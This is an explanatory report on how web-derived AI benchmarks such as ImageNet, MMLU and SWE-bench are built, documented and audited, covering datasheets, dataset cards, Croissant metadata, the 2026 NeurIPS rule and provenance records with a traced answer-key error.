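# Documenting and checking AI benchmarks built from web data, and what this can guarantee

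## What is a web-derived benchmark, and what is there to document?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a groove in a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights. An item is one test case, such as a photograph to classify, an exam question to answer, or a fault in a program to repair. Each item has a label, the answer that the builders recorded as correct. The scoring rule compares the system's answer with the label, and the score is usually the share of items on which they agree. A system that gives the correct label for 45,000 of 50,000 photographs has an accuracy of 90 percent.

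*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some broader phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the recorded answer. People use the score as evidence about the phenomenon. Developers advertise new models with such scores, and Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to matter a great deal when regulators decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act.

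A web-derived benchmark is one whose items its builders collected wholly or mostly from material already online, usually by automatic means.

### Why builders turn to the web

Benchmark builders use web data mainly for scale. In 2010 PASCAL VOC, then a standard image benchmark, had 20 object classes and 19,737 images, while that year's ImageNet challenge had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that a small group of annotators could no longer do the work at that size. Cost is another reason. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write in private and admits that this approach is "resource-intensive". A third reason is realism, since a bug report that a real user filed against a real program is arguably more representative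 of software work than an invented exercise.

Sometimes the reason is simply that the material was there. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed drew their items only from readily accessible datasets, which statisticians call convenience sampling, and that another 27 percent did so in part. (Plenty of builders still write items themselves. Handcrafted items appear in 43.3 percent of the benchmarks, often alongside items from elsewhere.)

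### The assembly line

Most web-derived benchmarks are built in similar steps, though the order varies and some builders skip a few. The things to document are the choices builders make at each step, which are not visible in the finished items.

| Step | What the builders do | What there is to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a source | Pick search engines, websites, an archive or a code host | Which ones, when and why |
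| Query or crawl | Send search terms, or download in bulk | The exact queries, their languages, the dates, the address of each item |
| Filter | Drop material that fails a rule | Each rule, and how many items it removed |
| Attach labels automatically | Take the label from the query, a catalogue entry, an answer key or a software test | Where the label came from, and what each category means |
| Remove duplicates | Compare items and delete copies | The method, and which parts of the data it compared |
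| Check by hand | Ask people to judge items or labels | Who they were, what question they answered, how many items they saw |
| Release | Publish the items, sometimes withholding the test labels | The version, the licence, any later corrections |

### The original construction of ImageNet

ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that a group at Princeton University introduced in 2009, remains the standard example of this kind of construction. Its class names come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept (Deng, Dong and colleagues, *ImageNet*, 2009). WordNet has around 80,000 such sets for nouns. A word with several meanings can belong to several sets. "Crane", for example, has one set for the bird and another for the machine (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

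The team sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team added more queries. If a concept's WordNet definition contained the name of a broader concept, they added that name to the query. For "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates within each concept, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average. They needed that many because only about 10 percent of image search results were accurate at the time, and the goal was 500 to 1,000 clean images per concept.

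Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, did the cleaning. Each worker saw the definition of one concept, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and judged whether each image contained an object of that kind. The instructions encouraged workers to accept images even if they were cluttered or the object was partly hidden, for variety.

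Workers disagreed more about some concepts than others, so the team set the required number of votes separately for each concept. At least 10 people voted on each image in an initial random sample, and the team used those votes to calculate the probability that an image was good, given its tally. Two "yes" votes and no "no" votes gave a probability of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", and a third "yes" vote raised the latter to only 0.90. Workers then voted on each remaining image until its probability reached a preset threshold.

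An earlier dataset, TinyImages, was also built by sending WordNet's words to search engines, but no one checked the results. Deng and colleagues put its share of clean images at 10 to 25 percent, which suggests that the votes helped a great deal.

The database became a benchmark in 2010, when the annual ImageNet challenge began. The organisers chose 1,000 classes, took the training images from the database, and gathered new images by the same procedure for validation and testing. Since 2012 the benchmark has had about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and the organisers keep the test labels private. In 2012 they also replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Since then, 120 of the 1,000 classes have been dog breeds, so an ImageNet score partly measures how well a model tells breeds apart.

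### The search query largely fixed the label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that each ImageNet image already had a label when it came back from the search engine, namely the WordNet concept behind the query. Workers could only accept or reject that label. They could not move an image from "rifle" to "assault rifle", though both are ImageNet classes, and they did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so a worker who saw a small terrier under the name of one breed had little reason to reject it.

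To find out how much this mattered, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image they assembled about 14 possible labels by combining the recorded label with the top five predictions from each of ten image classifiers. They then asked new workers the original yes-or-no question about each label separately. For nearly 40 percent of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the recorded one. Many of the photographs show more than one object, so a second label can be just as valid as the first, and the 40 percent is therefore not an error rate. But workers often accepted several labels even when they saw only one object. They chose far fewer when a different task showed them the competing labels side by side, so the form of the question was partly responsible for the extra labels.

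So when two classes were similar, the vote was a weak safeguard, and the label depended on how well the search engine had matched the image to the query. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who have since relabelled the validation images, also conclude in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that when an image could have several labels, the query typically determined which one it got.

### Other places that labels come from

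Archives supply labels through their catalogues. RVL-CDIP, the usual benchmark for classifying scanned documents, has 400,000 pages in 16 categories such as "letter", "budget" and "invoice". The pages come from about seven million documents that became public through litigation against American tobacco companies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that nobody documented who assigned the categories (probably library staff) and that the original release did not define them. The typical fault is that categories are not clearly separated, so scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice".

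Published exams come with answer keys, and the typical fault in benchmarks built from them is a copying error. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, consists of questions that students gathered from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reports questions whose answer is B in the source but C in the benchmark. Questions can also lose context when they are copied. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

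Programming benchmarks use software tests in place of labels. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It kept changes that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, then ran the tests before and after each change. That left 2,294 tasks. A system passes a task if its fix makes the failing tests pass and breaks nothing that worked before. The typical fault is a test that rejects correct work. In one case that OpenAI describes, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

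Builders can now automate nearly the whole process. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from roughly 580,000 candidate tasks. An AI agent worked out how to install each project and run its tests, and three language models judged whether each problem description was clear enough. A task was kept only if all three approved. This produced 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, and no human checked them individually. The collection is mainly for training AI systems, where a bad task probably does less harm than it would in a benchmark, but builders could use the same method to make a benchmark.

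### Provenance, curation and manual validation

Most of what a builder can document falls under provenance, curation or manual validation. Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what was done to it, by whom and when. Curation is the selection, filtering, deduplication and labelling that turn raw material into a benchmark. In manual validation, people check items or labels. They may check all of them, or check a sample to judge the whole set, which is called a spot check. ImageNet used both kinds of check. Workers voted on the candidate images, and the challenge organisers later spot-checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found 5 errors, which they reported as 99.7 percent precision.

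Builders can record all this in a paper, or in standard forms such as datasheets and dataset cards, but often they have not. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarking and report that it is frequently hard to trace who created a benchmark's data, when and how.

### Four separate questions

Suppose the documentation does exist and looks thorough. A reader who wants to rely on a score still has four different things to ask.

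1. Is the record true? The documentation may or may not match what the builders did and where the items came from. Settling this takes the original sources, the code and the logs.
2. Are the labels right? This is a matter of going back to the items with a clear definition of each category and enough expertise to apply it.
3. Do the items represent the target population, meaning the people, settings or tasks about which the score should tell us something? Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its authors choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how the model copes with large numbers, however accurate the answer key.
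4. Does the score support the claim? Researchers call this construct validity. Only 53.4 percent of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for it.

Measurement specialists often treat the third question, coverage, as part of the fourth, under the name "content validity". It is practical to keep them separate because one can investigate coverage from the items and the population alone, while the fourth question also depends on the system being tested, including whether its training data included the items. Repeating the test answers neither question. As the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still cover too little of its subject.

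ImageNet shows that the answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the next is no. Even if the published account of its construction is accurate, the labels can be wrong. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12 percent of the labels in the validation set to be incorrect, whereas the organisers' spot check suggested 0.3 percent for the test set. If every label were corrected, the photographs would still date from 2012 or earlier, and Volkov and colleagues caution that some may no longer resemble what their class looks like today ("cellular telephone" is one of the classes). And if the photographs were current as well, a high score might still not mean that a system recognises objects as people do. For example, most people would name the military uniform as the main object in some images labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, yet classifiers tend to answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras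 and colleagues suspect that the classifiers have learned a pattern in the dataset, in which uniforms often appear under that label and helmets seldom appear under "military uniform". Relying on this pattern raises scores on ImageNet but may be useless elsewhere.

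## What do datasheets, dataset cards and metadata files record, and how fully are they completed?

The datasheet is the best-known form for documenting a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They revised their questions over roughly two years, testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The final version, published in 2021, has about 50 questions in seven sections, which follow a dataset from the decision to build it through to its upkeep after release. Builders answer in prose. The form suits both training data and benchmarks, and some of its questions matter more than others for web data.

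| Section | A question that matters for web data | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did the builders create the dataset, and who funded it? | Items chosen for one purpose may suit another badly |
| Composition | Are the items a sample of a larger set, and how did the builders verify that the sample is representative? | A score carries over to the larger set only if the sample resembles it |
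| Composition | Does the dataset contain the material itself, or only links to it? | Linked pages can change or disappear |
| Collection process | When did the builders collect the material, and when did its authors create it? | Models may have trained on older material |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the builders keep the raw data, and is their software available? | Outsiders can then rerun the filters |
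| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | Builders often know of weaknesses that are hard to see in the items |
| Distribution | Do third parties hold rights over the material? | Builders seldom own what they find online |
| Maintenance | Is there an erratum, and will the builders correct wrong labels? | A correction can change scores, so users need to know which version they have |

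Gebru and colleagues want builders to read the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. After trials with product teams, they reworded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Teams also tended to avoid a separate section on law and ethics in an early draft, so the final version spreads those questions over the other sections, where teams were more likely to answer them.

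The example datasheet attached to the final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" describes a web-derived dataset, the film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee collected for research on distinguishing positive texts from negative ones. It records that the reviews come from an online newsgroup archive, that the labels are based on the reviewers' star ratings, and that Pang and Lee took at most 40 reviews from any one author. It also records that nobody tested whether the sample was representative and that some of the automatic filtering was "unspecified". It lists as unknown when the reviews were collected, who collected them and with what tools, because Gebru and colleagues had not built the dataset and were working from its published documentation. They had chosen this dataset largely because they thought its documentation exemplary. Since even good documentation can lack these details,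 it is not surprising that datasheets written years after the data was collected have gaps, though an explicit "unknown" is more useful to a reader than no entry.

A datasheet is the builders' own account of their dataset. Gebru and colleagues wrote in their January 2020 draft that datasheets are not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition" or as a demonstration of construct validity, although a datasheet may contain enough information to show that construct validity is lacking. The final version omits this sentence, but the caution still applies.

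### Forms for language data, hosting sites and benchmarks

Other forms cover questions that the datasheet omits or treats briefly. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for collections of text and speech, contain more detail about people, and may include the native language or socioeconomic status of those who labelled the data. These details matter when a label is a judgement, since people from different backgrounds may disagree about whether a remark is an insult.

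A dataset card is shorter, and users see it on the page from which they download the data. The most common template is that of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. According to Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, it has five sections:

- Dataset Description: a summary, the languages, and the tasks and metrics for which people use the data.
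- Dataset Structure: a sample item, the meaning of each field, and the division into training and test data.
- Dataset Creation: the reason for building the dataset, the sources, the labelling process and any sensitive personal information.
- Considerations for Using the Data: social impact, biases and other limitations.
- Additional Information: the curators, the licence and how to cite the work.

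The template has no heading for errata or maintenance. This omission matters for a benchmark because people keep finding wrong labels for years after release.

Datasheets and dataset cards have little room for the scoring rule. Two newer forms, BenchmarkCards (2024) and Eval Factsheets (December 2025), describe the benchmark or evaluation as a whole, including its intended use and scoring method. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much there is to add. Under its criteria, drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers, developers should define the ability they are testing, explain how the task represents it, and describe how users should and should not interpret the score. They should also give the scores that people and random guessing achieve, because a reader who does not know that guessing earns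 25 percent on a four-option exam may think 30 percent is a modest success. Finally, they should report statistical significance and publish the scoring code.

Reuel and colleagues then graded 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria of this kind. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark and agreed on every score. A benchmark received 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. Quality varied widely, and most benchmarks neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made those results easy to replicate. The criteria cover good practice in general, from involving experts to commenting code, so a high total doesn't mean that anyone checked the labels.

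### Croissant, a format for machines

A program cannot do much with prose answers. Croissant is a metadata format in which each piece of information has its own named field, so that software can find it. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, describe its four parts. For an image benchmark, they would look roughly like this:

1. General metadata: the name, description, licence and creators of the benchmark.
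2. Files: where each file is and what format it has.
3. Record sets: the logical structure of the data. Each record might have a field "image" and a field "label", with a data type for each.
4. Machine-learning semantics: which records belong to the test set, and which field holds the label.

With this, common machine-learning software can load the data without custom code. (Croissant also has a provenance model for linking data to its sources.)

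Software can generate and check much of the metadata file because details such as file sizes and column types can be read from the data. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three sites that host datasets, generate a basic Croissant file when someone uploads data. Al Attrach and colleagues found mistakes in such files, including identification numbers recorded as text and blank entries for the structure of medical waveform recordings. Their own tool reads the data files directly, and its output agreed with reference metadata in 97 to 100 percent of cases on several test collections. When they deliberately removed a file or renamed a column, validation caught the change.

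The responsible-AI fields are different. There are 20 of them, and they cover much the same ground as a datasheet:

- Collection: the method, the type of method, the raw sources, the period of collection and the handling of missing data.
- Processing: cleaning, later modifications and the filling in of missing values.
- Labelling: the procedure, the platform, the analysis of label quality, the number of labels per item, the demographics of the annotators and any automatic tools.
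- Use and upkeep: intended uses, limitations, biases, social impact, sensitive personal information and a maintenance plan.

If a dataset contains 50,000 photographs, its builders have to write down who labelled them and in which months they were downloaded, because no program can work this out from the photographs.

Some of the datasheet's questions have no dedicated metadata field. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 core fields and 20 responsible-AI fields, and none of the 30 is specifically for funding, consent, sampling strategy or the scoring rule. A benchmark's builder can record these in the free-text fields, but if they are left out, there will be no empty field to show the omission.

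### The NeurIPS rule of 2026

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. Its rules matter because researchers value publication there. When the track began in 2021, the organisers encouraged authors to use datasheets and similar forms, and they later made a Croissant file compulsory. Al Attrach and colleagues could retrieve this file for 426 of the 497 papers in the 2025 track.

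In 2026 the organisers began requiring every dataset submission to include responsible-AI metadata in its Croissant file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). They argue that standard information on how a dataset was created, its limits and its purpose helps researchers avoid misuse and misleading conclusions. They describe a "minimal set" of fields, and under the NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines, authors should fill in the 20 fields "where relevant". Authors should put the information in the file wherever possible but may link to a section of their paper when needed.

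Authors run the file through an online validator before submitting, and reviewers see the same results. The validator tests whether the file is valid and sufficiently complete, and whether software can fetch and load the data (according to the guidelines, this may not be possible for every dataset). If the file is invalid or the data are inaccessible, the organisers may reject the submission without review. If responsible-AI metadata is missing, the submission is flagged during review, which seems a milder penalty.

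These tests are useful because nobody can audit a dataset they can't download. But only the loading test involves the data itself, and none of the tests compares a description with what the builders did. Suppose the builders of an exam benchmark write that three people checked every answer, when one person checked a tenth of them. The file would still be valid, the field would still be filled in and the data would still load. To find the mistake, someone would need to see the annotation logs or ask the annotators.

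Honest entries can also mislead. Arda and colleagues asked annotators to judge whether entries for the field "publisher" matched the papers, and agreement was slightly worse than chance. Some annotators took the publisher to be the site that hosts the data, others the conference, and others the authors' employer. A builder may therefore fill in the field truthfully and still mislead readers who interpret it differently. An entry can also give a false impression even when its meaning is clear. The ImageNet organisers reported 99.7 percent precision, and that figure would pass today as an entry for label quality, although Volkov and colleagues found far more errors in the validation set than it suggests.

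### Dataset cards in 2022 and 2023

Two audits of Hugging Face show how many builders voluntarily filled in these forms in the early years of the site's dataset collection.

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, collected every dataset card on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. Of 6,758 datasets, 71.52 percent had no card or an empty one. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 321 of the remaining cards and compared the text under each heading with what the template calls for. About two-thirds of the cards had some content in the sections on description and structure, but only 17 percent had any in the section on how the dataset was created, and 9 percent in the section on considerations for use. Information about the annotators appeared in 12 percent of the cards, the sources of the data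 in 18 percent, the curators in 21 percent and the licence in 41 percent. In mid-2022, then, the cards that had been filled in usually described a dataset's structure but not where the data came from.

By March 2023 the site had 24,065 datasets, more than three times as many as in the earlier count. Yang and colleagues found that 7,433 of them (30.9 percent) had a card with something in it. That share had hardly changed, so documentation had grown about as fast as the site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0 percent had all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9 percent of those with no downloads.

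Yang and colleagues measured completeness with a program that looked for the exact section titles and checked whether any text followed. It would count a card with one sentence under each title as complete, but not a thorough card that used other titles. In the popular cards, most of which were evidently filled in under considerations for use, that section was usually brief and made up just 2.1 percent of the text.

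A famous benchmark is more likely to have a non-empty card than the overall share suggests. Datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95.0 percent of all downloads, and the top 82 datasets accounted for 80 percent. The reason is unclear. Good cards may attract users, but popular datasets also attract people willing to improve their cards, and well-funded teams tend to produce both popular datasets and good cards.

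Both audits are dated. Hugging Face now has more than 500,000 public datasets, and the newer ones may not follow the same pattern. The audits also cover datasets of every kind, most of which are probably not benchmarks.

### Documentation in NeurIPS papers

NeurIPS papers are a more favourable sample, since reviewers read them and the organisers encourage documentation. Several groups have examined papers from the track's first three years, 2021 to 2023, before Croissant was compulsory.

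*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers that introduced new datasets: all of those from 2021 and 2022, and 80 of the 193 from 2023. Datasheets accompanied 48 percent of the papers from 2021, 62 percent from 2022 and 53 percent from 2023. These are minimum figures, because the review looked only at the submitted material and some authors may have put a datasheet elsewhere. The share did not rise steadily over the three years. Ethical concerns of any kind came up in 40 percent of the papers.

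More than half of the papers, 136, used data that others had already recorded, mostly public data. Wu and colleagues had trouble working out how these data were obtained, because authors wrote that they "collected" or "exported" data, which could mean a direct download, a request to a site's programming interface or scraping. Criteria for manual curation were also often missing. Authors who gathered their own data from scratch, with cameras or in a laboratory, generally described the process in detail, so documentation was worst for the kind of collection that web-derived benchmarks depend on.

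*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) judged the quality of documentation as well as its presence. It assessed 60 datasets against 18 elements drawn largely from the practice of archives and libraries, such as whether the dataset's creators explain how they chose their sources and define the population that the data represent. Two reviewers graded each of the 30 datasets in the final round, and their agreement was high. The best dataset met the minimum standard on 86 percent of the elements and the worst on 39 percent. The weakest areas were environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management. Arguably, a benchmark can be sound without a statement of its environmental footprint, so the percentages partly reflect how far machine-learning researchers share archivists' concerns.

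In an earlier stage of the same project, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, looked for the forms that accompanied 25 of the datasets. Six datasets had none. Among the other 19, some authors had altered the standard datasheet or checklist and left out essential details about curation, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify independently. Whether a form is "complete" also depends on who reads it, at least for the open-ended questions. For one dataset, the reviewers gave the discussion of ethics all three possible marks: one was fully satisfied, another recognised typical statements and expected more, and the third found them insufficient.

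NeurIPS dataset papers discuss the limits and social concerns of their data more often than papers in data journals, which are scholarly journals devoted to describing datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares 232 NeurIPS dataset papers with papers from these journals. Limits on how far the data generalise appear in 65.08 percent of the NeurIPS papers and 8.14 percent of the journal papers. For social concerns, the figures are 58.36 and 12.35 percent. NeurIPS asks authors about these topics, which may well explain part of the gap, but the two groups also work in different fields with different habits.

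### Which fields dataset papers leave empty

The most detailed and most recent figures come from *CroissantMiner*, published in October 2026. Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers about datasets, mainly ones with many downloads on Hugging Face, to see which of the 30 Croissant fields each paper contains information for. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first recorded the entries for all 602. At least three people then compared every entry with the paper for 102 of them. The entries for the other 500 come from the model alone.

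| Information | In the 102 human-checked papers | In the 500 model-extracted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% | 100% |
| Collection method | 100% | 99% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Labelling procedure | 93% | 85% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Analysis of label quality | 67% | 43% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% | 41% |
| Maintenance plan | 51% | 35% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
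| Labelling platform | 34% | 34% |
| Period of collection | 26% | 21% |

Nearly every paper describes how its data were collected and labelled, but the specific facts a reader would need to check that description are often missing. Only about a quarter of the human-checked papers give the period of collection, although the people collecting the data would have known it. Without the dates, readers can't easily judge whether a model could have seen the items in training, or whether the photographs or questions are out of date. A third of these papers contain no analysis of label quality, and more than half give no information about who the annotators were.

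A field may be empty because it doesn't apply. If the labels come from software tests, for example, there are no annotators to describe. The information may also be recorded elsewhere. Only 24 percent of the human-checked papers state a licence, but builders often put it on the hosting page, and Arda and colleagues counted only what was in the paper. The differences between the two columns may not reflect real differences between the papers. The human-checked set has an answer on whether the builders still update the dataset for 100 percent of papers, and the model-extracted set has one for 8 percent. A gap that large more likely comes from how people and the model treated the field than from the papers.

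The model's first pass was in January 2026, before the new NeurIPS rule, so these rates can serve as a baseline for measuring the rule's effect. If the rule works, more papers, or at least their Croissant files, should include collection dates and annotator details.

### The cost to authors and the effect on readers

Writing a basic Croissant file by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes per dataset, according to a 2024 estimate from the format's developers, cited by Al Attrach and colleagues. The estimate predates the NeurIPS requirement to complete the responsible-AI fields. In surveys conducted after the acceptance decisions for the 2025 track, 16 percent of authors reported difficulties with their submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating the Croissant file. These surveys could have missed authors who gave up before submitting. Datasheets take longer than metadata files, and Gebru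 and colleagues note in their 2020 draft that an organisation that describes its data candidly may also expose itself to legal risk or give away proprietary information. Builders who have scraped copyrighted material therefore have an incentive to withhold the most revealing answers, which are the riskiest to give.

Language models can do part of this work. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems on filling in the 30 fields from a paper, and the best one, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Stronger models have come out since and would presumably do better. Of the entries that annotators objected to in the first pass, 43.0 percent were incomplete and only 9.7 percent were invented. But even a perfect system of this kind can only copy what is in the paper, so it should leave the collection dates blank if the paper doesn't give them.

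Gebru and colleagues also object to automation because they want builders to reflect on what they are doing, and builders who never read the questions will not do so. Practitioners' needs also weigh against automation. In interviews that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, people who work with machine-learning data noted that knowledge nobody writes down is at risk of being lost.

Yang and colleagues asked people to rate dataset cards and found that comprehensive content strongly shaped their opinion of a card's overall quality. These ratings record impressions, and neither they nor download counts would show whether a reader who admired a card then used the dataset for something its builders warn against. The experience with product teams is in some ways better evidence because it concerns what people did. Teams skipped questions on law and ethics in one layout of the form and were more willing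 to answer them in another, so the design of a form affects what people disclose.

### Useful record or form-filling exercise?

The best argument for documentation is that it lets other people find mistakes. Because Deng and colleagues had published ImageNet's voting procedure, Tsipras and colleagues could repeat it a decade later and expose its weakness. RVL-CDIP's categories came without definitions, so an auditor who finds a cheque under "invoice" cannot be certain that it is an error. Publishing the procedure made ImageNet's builders look worse, but it also made their benchmark much easier to correct.

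Documentation also makes the builder's choices visible. A builder who has to record the languages of the search queries may notice that they were all in English, and a reviewer can catch this if the builder misses it.

The argument against compulsory fields is that people learn to satisfy the form. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that conference policies mostly ask for descriptive metadata and set no measurable standard for data quality. An author can write "the data may contain biases" under biases and "see Section 3" under collection, and pass every automatic test without telling the reader anything useful. Compulsory fields probably make such answers more common, because authors who would otherwise have left them blank have to write something. Language models will make these answers better written and therefore harder to recognise.

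The NeurIPS rule still seems worth the effort. Half an hour, or even a day, is little time compared with building a benchmark, and reviewers can challenge a vague answer under a standard heading more easily than an omission in a 40-page paper. How much the rule achieves will depend on whether they do. It would help if they concentrated on entries that an outsider can verify: the exact queries, the dates, the number of judgements per item, the share of items that a person looked at, and a saved copy of the raw data. A statement like "the data may contain biases" is too vague to refute, but a date range can be proved wrong, for instance by a photograph in the set that was taken after the last day of collection.

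## Can an item be traced back to its source?

Checking a claim about an item's origin, such as its collection date, requires finding the source. Volkov and colleagues did this for a photograph of a snake that ImageNet labels "Saharan horned viper", a species non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. A reverse image search led to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. This was better evidence of the species than the picture itself, so the team changed the label to "sidewinder". Such searches take time and can fail, so it helps if builders record each item's origin when they collect it.

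### What a usable record holds

| Element | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Where to look for the original | Whether the page still exists, and whether it was itself a copy |
| Retrieval date | The material was online by that day | How long it had been online before |
| Stored copy | What the page contained on that day | Whether the content was right |
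| Content hash | A file is identical to the one the builders had | Whether the label is right |
| Licence | The terms that someone declared | Whether that person held the rights |
| Each transformation | The steps at which an error could have entered | Whether a step worked as intended |
| Person or program responsible | Whom to ask, and which other items to suspect | Whether they did the work well |

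A hash is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. The usual function, SHA-256, gives 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the published one, the file is almost certainly identical to the one that was published. A match doesn't show that the contents are correct, because an exam file published with a wrong answer key will still match its hash. Hashes are also poor at finding reposts, because resizing a photograph changes its hash even if the picture looks the same. Anyone who can replace a file can usually replace a hash stored next to it, so it is safer to publish the hash somewhere else as well.

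A stored copy is more useful than a hash because people can read it, but builders can't always keep one. They may have no right to republish the material, and sometimes they have to delete it. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) recounts that LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset, was taken down from Hugging Face after people reported thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. If only the hash survives, someone who still holds a file can show that it is the same file, but nobody can recover the file from the hash.

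### The PROV-O model

These elements are easier to use if every builder records them in the same way. W3C, which sets web standards, published *PROV-O* (2013) as a vocabulary for this purpose. It describes the history of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a web page, a question or a label. An activity, such as scraping or filtering, "occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities", in Dublin Core's definition. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity or an entity.

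A few standard relations connect them:

- "used" links an activity to an entity it started from.
- "wasGeneratedBy" links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- "wasDerivedFrom" links an entity to an earlier one. "wasQuotedFrom" is a special case for copying all or part of a source, and "wasRevisionOf" is another for new editions.
- "wasAssociatedWith" links an activity to an agent, and "wasAttributedTo" does the same for an entity.

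Activities can have start and end times. A set of provenance statements can also have its own provenance, so a builder can record, for example, that someone reconstructed the history from old emails five years later.

### One exam question, step by step

A hawk flying at a height of 180 metres drops its prey, which falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45. How far does the prey travel before it hits the ground? It lands 90 metres away horizontally, so the answer is the length of the curve from x = 0 to x = 90:

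$$L=\int_0^{90}\sqrt{1+\left(\tfrac{2x}{45}\right)^2}\,dx\approx 209.1 \text{ metres}$$

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced one question through three benchmarks. SciBench, a collection of college-level science problems, has the correct answer, 209.1 metres. The problem was then converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, and a language model wrote the wrong options. During the conversion, the key became B, 198.7 metres, although the correct answer is option F. The question and its wrong key were later reused in JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses.

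In PROV-O, the history would look roughly like this:

| Entity | Recorded answer | Activity that generated it | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench problem 8.1.37 | 209.1 m | Copying a problem and its answer | SciBench's builders |
| MMLU-Pro question 8762 | B, 198.7 m | Converting the problem to ten options | MMLU-Pro's builders and a language model |
| JudgeBench pair | The response that chose B | Sampling responses from GPT-4o and comparing them with the key | JudgeBench's builders and their checking programs |

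The statements about the middle row, in PROV-O's notation, might be:

```
:mmlu_pro_8762
   a prov:Entity ;
   prov:wasDerivedFrom     :scibench_8_1_37 ;
   prov:wasGeneratedBy     :conversion_to_ten_options .

:conversion_to_ten_options
   a prov:Activity ;
   prov:used               :scibench_8_1_37 ;
   prov:wasAssociatedWith  :mmlu_pro_team, :option_writing_model .
```

A full record would add the address and retrieval date of the SciBench file, its hash and licence, and the dates of the conversion.

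With this record, an auditor can compare the answers in the first two rows and see that the error entered during the conversion. The auditor still can't tell whether the language model, a script or a person moved the key. For that, the builders would have to record writing the options, shuffling them and assigning the letter as separate activities. A program would also accept the record with either answer, so someone has to work out the integral to find out that there is an error.

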